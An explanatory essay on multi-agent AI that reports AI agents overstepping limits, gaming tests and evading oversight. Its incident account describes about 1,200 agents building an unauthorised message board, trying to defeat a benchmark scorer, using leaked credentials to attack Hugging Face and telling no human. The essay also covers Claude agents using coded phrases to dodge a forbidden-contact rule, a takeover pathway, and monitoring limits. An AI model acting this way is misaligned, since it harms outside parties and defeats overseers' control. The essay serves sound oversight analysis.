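The models could learn these phrases from the text they read, without new weights. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports more than 850,000 model calls and close to 50 billion tokens, an average of nearly 59,000 tokens per call. An agent rarely writes that much at once, so most of the tokens were probably text the models read, such as instructions, notes and earlier messages. A phrase can persist in that text for as long as agents keep reading it.

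Some expressions are easy to work out with a little help. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the phrase presumably means that the paper became more accurate with each of three reviews. DeepSeek agents used "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others, a meaning that a reader could almost guess.

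Other phrases remain obscure. One DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, and to ghost someone is to ignore them. SmarterArticles points out that readers can work out what the parts of the sentence mean. However, it is still unclear what the agent was claiming about the valve. Fernández de Lis reports that the researchers could not decipher this sentence or the phrase "mouthless action-change".

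### Two sets of figures for opaque messages

Press accounts disagree about how many messages were opaque. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full study, gives lower figures than Fernández de Lis:

| World | The Insider | Fernández de Lis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40% | almost 55% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 35% | almost 50% |
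| Claude | 30% | over 40% |
| DeepSeek | – | 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | – | under 5% for almost the whole run |

The two sets of figures probably measure different things, though neither article states this outright. Fernández de Lis describes levels the worlds reached within the first days, while The Insider seems to give each world's share over the whole run. This would explain why all three of The Insider's figures are lower and why the worlds come in the same order.

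The accounts also disagree about who judged the messages. Fernández de Lis writes that the researchers could not understand them, and SmarterArticles refers to human reviewers. The Insider says that other language models graded the messages, under instructions to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover each one's general meaning. It adds that the result is not the share of messages that the researchers failed to decipher. The Insider's account is more credible because it describes the grading procedure.

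A language model may be a poor judge of what a person can follow. Its grade also depends on how much of the earlier conversation it sees. A grader that reads one message at a time will probably mark "three cold hands" as opaque, but one that has seen the agents use "cold hands" for reviewers fifty times might not. The low figures for Qwen and Mistral show that the graders were not marking everything as opaque, which suggests that the worlds really differed, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

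The most-used phrase in the table of expressions comes from the Mistral world, which was among the easiest to read. Agents can evidently repeat a slogan thousands of times and remain clear, so the number of coined phrases is a poor guide to how hard a world is to follow.

Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder and chief scientist, concludes from the differences that emergent behaviour increases as models become more advanced, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. The three models his team considers most advanced did produce the most opaque messages. If that held for future models, a superintelligent group would be very hard to read. But Emergence ran each world only once. In the four-agent example, one random choice can decide which word the whole group uses, and early accidents might affect a world's style in the same way. Ten agents that copy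 each other also aren't ten independent tests of a model. Several runs of each world would show whether Gemini agents usually become opaque or just did so this time.

The study has not been peer reviewed. By late September, Emergence had published its configuration files and replays of the worlds but had not yet released the full transcripts it had announced, so outsiders could not regrade the messages.

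### Why the agents wrote this way

The usual explanation is efficiency. In *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, Niall Curry, a linguist at the University of Birmingham, pointed out that shared abbreviations reduce how much text agents need and therefore the cost of computing it. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) adds that developers reward models for finishing tasks. Unless something also rewards clear writing, a model may drop whatever the task does not need, including the connecting words that help an outsider follow the text.

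This fits "cold read" and "clean null" well, but not the 13-word sentence about the paper, which could be written more clearly in eight words as "A paper that improved after three independent reviews." Agents also don't save much text by repeating a warning nearly 5,000 times to others who already know it. Tony Thorne, who directs the archive of slang and new language at King's College London, compared the messages to *Finnegans Wake* and found an "Irish surrealist quality" in them. Models learn from a great deal of literature as well as technical writing, and a group that rereads its own metaphors may produce more of them, but this is only a guess. Nitta told *Science* that his team does not know exactly why the agents write like this.

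The rules of the simulation may also have influenced the vocabulary. SmarterArticles points out that agents with trust scores and reputations to lose have more reason to invent words for trust. Three of the four expressions in the table concern checking, responsibility or reputation. Agents that only repaired software would probably coin different words, and perhaps fewer.

### Seeing the messages without understanding them

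Nitta's main point is that people assume they can understand what an agent is doing if they can see what it writes, but that this assumption may fail when agents interact for a long time. Human overseers could then observe the agents without understanding them. This has already happened outside simulations, when METR's investigators had trouble reading some of the compressed messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

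An obvious reply is that human professions also have jargon and can still be supervised. A patient may not understand the notes in a hospital chart, but another doctor can. Thorne made a similar comparison to professional jargon, which members of a community understand and outsiders don't. A supervisor could learn the agents' terms or use a glossary. An expression that appears 1,472 times gives the glossary's compiler plenty of examples.

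This answers part of Nitta's point. A glossary can explain shorthand and settled metaphors such as "cold hands". It can't explain technical words that have no definite meaning, which Baronchelli also found among the messages. It also goes out of date as the agents coin new terms, and messages in the Emergence worlds became hard to read within days. Medical terms change more slowly, and doctors learn them over years of training that the profession controls.

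To test how much a glossary would help, Emergence could give its graders a list of the coined terms and have them judge the same messages again. If the share of opaque messages in the Gemini world fell from 40% to 5%, the problem would be mostly vocabulary. If it fell only to 35%, most of those messages would be opaque for some other reason, and supervisors would need to do more than learn the words.

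Developers can also discourage the drift during training. In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed that researchers can nudge the symbols agents develop in simple games towards meanings people recognise. This is harder for a group of deployed agents, because their dialect develops after training, but the company running them could still instruct them to write plainly and could check regularly that they do.

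Emergence promotes a different remedy, in which an agent would have to prove mathematically that an action is safe before taking it. Supervisors would then depend less on understanding the agents' conversation, but someone would have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof. That may be possible for a rule such as never spending more than a fixed budget, but it is much harder for one such as never misleading a customer. Emergence has an interest in the approach it promotes, so its warnings about reading agents' messages need independent confirmation.

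### Jargon and concealment

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to negotiate over a set of items and did not reward them for using grammatical English. The messages drifted into repetitive strings that worked for the negotiation but looked like nonsense to people. The researchers then changed the training to keep the language humanlike. Stories about machines with a secret language tend to overstate what happened. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) is a fairly mild example of the headlines. Others falsely claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear.

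GibberLink, a 2025 demonstration, caused similar excitement. Two voice agents on a phone call recognised each other as AI and switched from English to beeps. Their developers had programmed the switch, and the beeps carried ordinary text in a public format that anyone with the software could decode.

Coverage of Emergence World repeated the pattern. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) calls the language secret, and the El País headline says the agents' motive was "to shut humans out". According to The Insider, the study notes that shared jargon alone does not show an intention to hide anything. Baronchelli agrees that nobody has shown that the agents are deliberately hiding their conversations.

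Nitta disagrees, and his best evidence comes from the Claude world. The agents there worked out that the quickest way to grow their economy was to contact people outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. The agents then stopped using the word "contact" and pursued the same goal in coded phrases. Nitta says they appeared to behave when they noticed someone was watching, and he calls this deception.

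This episode is stronger evidence of concealment than odd vocabulary alone, because the wording changed in response to a rule. But it is a single episode, interpreted by the company's chief scientist. The agents might have learned only that messages containing "contact" got them into trouble, and rephrased them as people do when a filter rejects an email. If the full transcripts showed that the agents kept using the plain word wherever they thought nobody was reading, that would be much better evidence that they meant to deceive. Other experiments have studied messages that models deliberately hide in ordinary-looking text.

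A supervisor who relies on searching the logs can miss a violation whether the agents are using jargon or deliberately avoiding her search. Suppose she forbids outside contact and searches for "contact" a week later. If the agents have been using new phrases for it, she finds nothing and concludes that they obeyed. Their motive matters once she discovers the phrases and adds them to a glossary. The glossary will keep working for a while if the agents were only using jargon, because they have no reason to stop, but agents that were avoiding her search can change their words again.

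## What communicating agents can do together

Agents that share a language can combine their work, whether or not people can read that language. Suppose ten agents have to find out why a shop's website loses orders. They can search ten parts of the code at the same time, with one specialising in the database and another in the payment system. An agent that finds a clue can tell the other nine so they don't repeat the search, and a second agent can check a repair before it goes live.

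The ten agents can also interfere with each other's work. Writing and reading messages takes computing power that they could have used on the code, and two of them may edit the same file. If one agent wrongly reports that the database is fine, the other nine may stop looking there. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares groups of agents to firms, which can benefit from growth up to a point and then be harmed by it. On that view, it is useful to ask whether one more agent would help more than it hinders.

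### How many independent opinions a group has

Agents can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. Suppose N agents each forecast a shop's monthly sales, and the shop averages the forecasts. Each agent's errors average zero over many months and have variance σ², the average squared error. The correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same.

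To find the variance of the average, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of M independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be just as accurate:

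M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.1, M is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The table gives M for other cases.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If ρ is above 0, M stays below 1/ρ however many agents there are, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the agents share. If one agent's forecast is typically off by 10% and ρ is 0.1, the average of 1,000 forecasts is still typically off by 3.2%. If the errors were independent, it would typically be off by 0.3%.

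ρ is probably high for identical copies of a model, because they had the same training. It is still below 1, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random and the copies may read different documents. ρ is hard to estimate for a new problem, since measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. A company that asks 1,000 copies may be getting the equivalent of ten independent opinions, or only two.

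Communication can raise ρ. If the agents read each other's forecasts before making their own, an early mistake can spread to all the forecasts. The shop can avoid this by collecting the forecasts before the agents talk.

The formula applies to averaging, and roughly to voting, but not to work that agents divide. A thousand copies can search a thousand different folders, although they may all overlook the same kind of clue. Copies of one model should therefore be much better at sharing out work than at catching each other's mistakes. Agents can also settle some questions by running a program to see whether it works, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

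### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when teams of agents outperform a single agent, using 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more computing power.

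They compared a single agent with four types of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. Debating teams exchanged messages over several rounds. In led teams, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. Hybrid teams had a leader and also let members message each other. The table shows the average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
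|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (led) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debating) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debating) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (led) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

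Financial analysis gained the most because it divides easily. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the leader combined their findings. Planning in Minecraft lost the most. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a leader gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing, and spent much of its budget on messages.

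Averaged over all tasks and types of team, having more agents lowered the success rate by 0.3%. But the fixed limit on computing power explains part of the losses. Without that limit, a team could let one member do the whole planning task and do no worse than a single agent. The experiment shows how best to use limited computing power, and it may underestimate what a company with plenty of chips could get from a large group.

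Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. On the office tasks, however, debating teams gained a little even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. With only six sets of tasks, the effect was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same set.

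If the rule holds for future models, a more capable model will need a team for fewer of today's tasks, but it could still use one for problems it cannot yet solve alone. Success rates rose steadily with model capability, with no sign of acceleration, so these experiments don't support the idea that smarter members make a team disproportionately better. However, the best models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are far weaker than the newest ones.

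Mixing different models helps only if the added models are good enough. Under the formula for M, mixing should help because different models' errors should be less alike, but it mostly didn't in a small trial of 13 mixed teams doing web research. Mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

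### How mistakes spread in a team

The experiment estimated, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating teams and 4.4 times for led teams. But independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with 53%. The error amplification measure also did little to predict which teams succeeded once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency.

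Direct counts of factual errors are more informative. Teams whose members or leader checked the work made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. In financial analysis, where the answers are numbers and easy to compare, they made 31.4% fewer. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Teams with a leader kept track of facts especially well, losing earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

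Teams that communicated more did not always make fewer mistakes. Hybrid teams, which had the most ways to communicate, misread messages or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for led teams. Their rounding and conversion errors also grew as agents passed numbers along.

### The cost of adding agents

A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while teams that debated and teams with a leader needed 26 to 28, and hybrid teams needed 44. If every agent talks to every other, communication grows quickly with team size. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400.

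Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when its agents debated, and gained little from more than five when they had a leader. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number in web development, where token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose after that. But this measures token use, not the quality of the websites, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

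Agents can avoid most of the 719,400 conversations by posting messages where everyone can read them, so these numbers are not a general limit on group size. Each agent writes a message once, however many others need it, and reads only what seems relevant. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents organised themselves this way without permission.

### The message board of July 2026

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were not superintelligent, and they communicated in text, without latent communication. About 95% of them ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

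OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Because of mistakes in the benchmark, an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another and leave text.

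On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the store to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About half of these shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to stop.

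Within an hour, one agent on the board proposed a way to work out the hidden data for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Every agent using the board could then have had the answer without finding it for itself.

The agents didn't submit these answers, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have had perfect scores on the first night, but they spent most of the next few days trying to defeat the check. The 1,200 agents were copies of one model, and they had read the same paper, drawn the same wrong conclusion and repeated it to each other, so on this question they were little better than a single agent.

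### A coordinator, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task as the founder arrived, with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent wrote in its chain of thought that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to other agents.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for projects to deceive the imagined scorer. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. But the coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and many agents chose their own projects. The result was therefore less centralised than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries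 from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, VETO blocked a proposal, and some files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

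The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. When nobody answered in time, it went ahead. Another agent found that someone had changed its team's files despite a HOLD, so the next job would have run the wrong program.

As the board filled up, messages became hard to find, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Nobody wrote to the first one, but other agents copied the second, much as words spread in the naming game. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

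Other agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies are easier to coordinate because they can say less to each other, though the same similarity makes them poor at catching each other's mistakes.

Each of the 1,200 agents came with its own computing budget, so adding one did not leave less for the others. The experiments with small teams therefore don't necessarily show that 1,200 agents were far too many. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but they can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much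 was a distraction.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

The group's clearest advantage was that when an experiment ended the run of the agent doing it, the other agents on the board could still use the result. An agent working alone gains nothing from such an experiment, because its run is over.

In one case, an agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its own computing environment because that might revive its task. It announced the attempt and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to try it again.

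The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit more volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that thought the scorer would reject them anyway because their records already contained a forbidden answer. One such agent had agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have gone ahead.

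In their chains of thought, agents often cited helping their "peers" or the "collective" as a reason. This resembles human self-sacrifice, but many of the volunteers had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they thought they were giving up very little. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Others were more cautious. The agent that first proposed an experiment to learn about the scorer cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting, because it decided the benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

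### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so they turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced and shared the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. Among agents that had already been on the board for several hours, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in all.

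Most of the agents joined without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By the analysts' count, which allowed several reasons per agent, 97 joined to get information about the scorer, 89 to get solutions or records of other agents' work, 25 because they had an assignment, and 21 to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

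The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher from a compromised account, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Far more often, an agent noted the problem and carried on, like the one that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

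None of the agents told a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. The agents' rules restrained them a little, but the agents asked each other for permission instead of asking the people in charge.

### When people noticed

OpenAI had seen warning signs before this board existed. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents in earlier runs caused an outage of the software store. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased an earlier message board. It approved new experiments on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, within about 20 hours of the first runs, agents had begun communicating through the new store.

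The attack had slowed before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This was nearly 12 days after the first request for help on the board.

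### What the investigators could not establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. They could not read all this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and they missed the most important findings.

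The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents seem more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. So the stories about holds, vetoes and volunteers are less certain than they sound. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying, but they cannot rule out that it misled them.

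The size of the group is better established. To test whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. The AI analysts traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to the agent responsible. But about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsification the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler cases. The count of 700 attackers also depends on the AI analysts' labels.

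Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training and what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to work with others in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the investigators could not test this. They also had no access to the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

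### Warning or accident

Cotra called the incident a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, she wrote, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some handed their projects to successors. She judged this to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

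She expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She does not predict a takeover in that time, but describes how one might follow. The hidden group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while it hands over more and more of its work to AI.

"More than half of the way" is a personal judgement, since nobody can measure that distance. The later steps also require agents to hide from people for a long time. The July agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have deceived people if they had concentrated on it.

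The competing view is that bad test conditions explain most of what happened. Agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat, and the shared store let them communicate. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and given some agents enough budget to run for days. On this view, the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating helped. This view implies that better isolation and a benchmark without impossible tasks would have prevented the incident.

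The impossible task explains how the attack began better than it explains how the agents behaved once they had met. It does not by itself explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others, or why none of the 1,200 reported an attack on an outside company. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same. This makes it less likely that one faulty benchmark was the main cause.

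Both explanations could be partly right. OpenAI could test them by running the same models on tasks that all have solutions, with a shared store cut off from the internet. If the agents then ignored each other, the impossible tasks were probably the main cause. If they built another board and used it to cheat, fixing the benchmark would not be enough to prevent this.

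## How much people can review, and how fast

Reviewers fall behind whenever agents act faster than people can check. Suppose agents produce 120 actions an hour that need checking and the reviewer can check 100. The backlog grows by 20 actions an hour, reaching 160 after an eight-hour day and 800 after a five-day week. By then a new action waits a full working day to be checked, and the wait keeps growing for as long as the agents run at this rate.

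A reviewer needs spare capacity even if she is faster than the agents on average, because work arrives unevenly. In a standard queueing model where actions arrive at random at an average of λ an hour and she can check an average of μ an hour, an action spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and under review. If she can check 100 an hour, the average is 6 minutes when 90 arrive each hour, an hour when 99 arrive, and ten hours when 99.9 arrive. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

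If nobody slows the agents down or adds reviewers, she has to skip some actions, skim them, or delegate the checking.

### Reading everything

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. If each were 50 words long, they would total about 3.5 million words. Marc Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies of reading and found an average speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that speed, one person would need about 245 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, to read them all.

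At the speed of ordinary prose, seven people reading full time could have finished the messages within the five days. But people read compressed technical messages much more slowly, and the messages were a small part of the record. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts. At one million tokens each, and three words for every four tokens, reading them once would take one person about 34 years of full-time work.

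### Reading a sample

Most supervisors can check only a sample. If they review a share s of all actions, chosen at random, and spot a bad one with probability d when they see it, the chance of catching at least one of n bad actions is

1 − (1 − s × d)^n

If people review 1% of actions and spot 80% of the bad ones they review, each bad action has a 0.8% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is about 8% after ten bad actions and 55% after a hundred. On average, the first bad action caught is the 125th.

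This works for faults that repeat. If an agent miscalculates tax on a hundred invoices a day, a reviewer will probably notice within a couple of days, and the company can then correct the earlier invoices. It fails for a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only backup of a database, because the chance of catching that act is 0.8%, and the reviewer may see it only after the backup is gone.

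Nor does repetition help if the reviewer can't recognise a certain fault at all, because d is then zero for that fault.

A filter that flags suspicious actions for review can greatly improve the odds of catching a bad one. If the filter flags half of all bad actions and the reviewer spots 80% of those, even a single bad action has a 40% chance of being caught.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

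Anthropic relies on such filters. In August 2026, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 11,000 people working eight hours every day.

An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system checks the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that people receive about 50 of those. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which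 people see about one in every one to two million.

Fifty cases a week is few enough that reviewers could spend hours on each. But what they catch depends almost entirely on the filter, and the reported figures don't include how many bad actions it misses. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

People could check the filter by reading transcripts it did not flag, but that only rules out common problems. If they read 1,000 at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% had problems. With 50 million transcripts a week, 0.3% is 150,000.

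### Code review after a doubling target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened when output grew faster than review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

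By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The load per reviewer had doubled, and the reviewing had changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
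| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the shares show only part of the change. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they did more careful reviewing in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The obvious measures of quality barely changed. Developers did not reverse a larger proportion of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures don't capture service failures or code that nobody at the company understands any more. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they come from one company with unusually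 generous AI budgets.

Other reports suggest the problem is common. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that larger and more numerous pull requests led to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review reported no less difficulty keeping up, though this could be because overloaded teams are more likely to turn to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too. The article also reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, was receiving 275 million saved changes a week by mid-2026, compared with about a billion in all of 2025.

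### Approval without scrutiny

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve too much. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82% to 46%.

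Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the requests, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve each action individually. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

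| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The whole session lasted eleven minutes, so long-term fatigue can't explain the result. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful either. Those who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

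The 40% probably overstates carelessness. Nearly 90% of the people asked about every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have welcomed that call. Excluding that call, their approval rate was about a third. They also knew that nothing real was at stake. Late in recruitment, Yan added people only to the rule-writing group, so the assignment was not fully random.

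Over longer periods, people tire of being asked for approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had permission to act without asking, which some users grant to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains.

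Companies are responding by asking users to approve fewer actions. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic's coding tool has by default let a classifier approve most actions in place of the user, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). This interrupts users less often, but they also see fewer of the agent's actions.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

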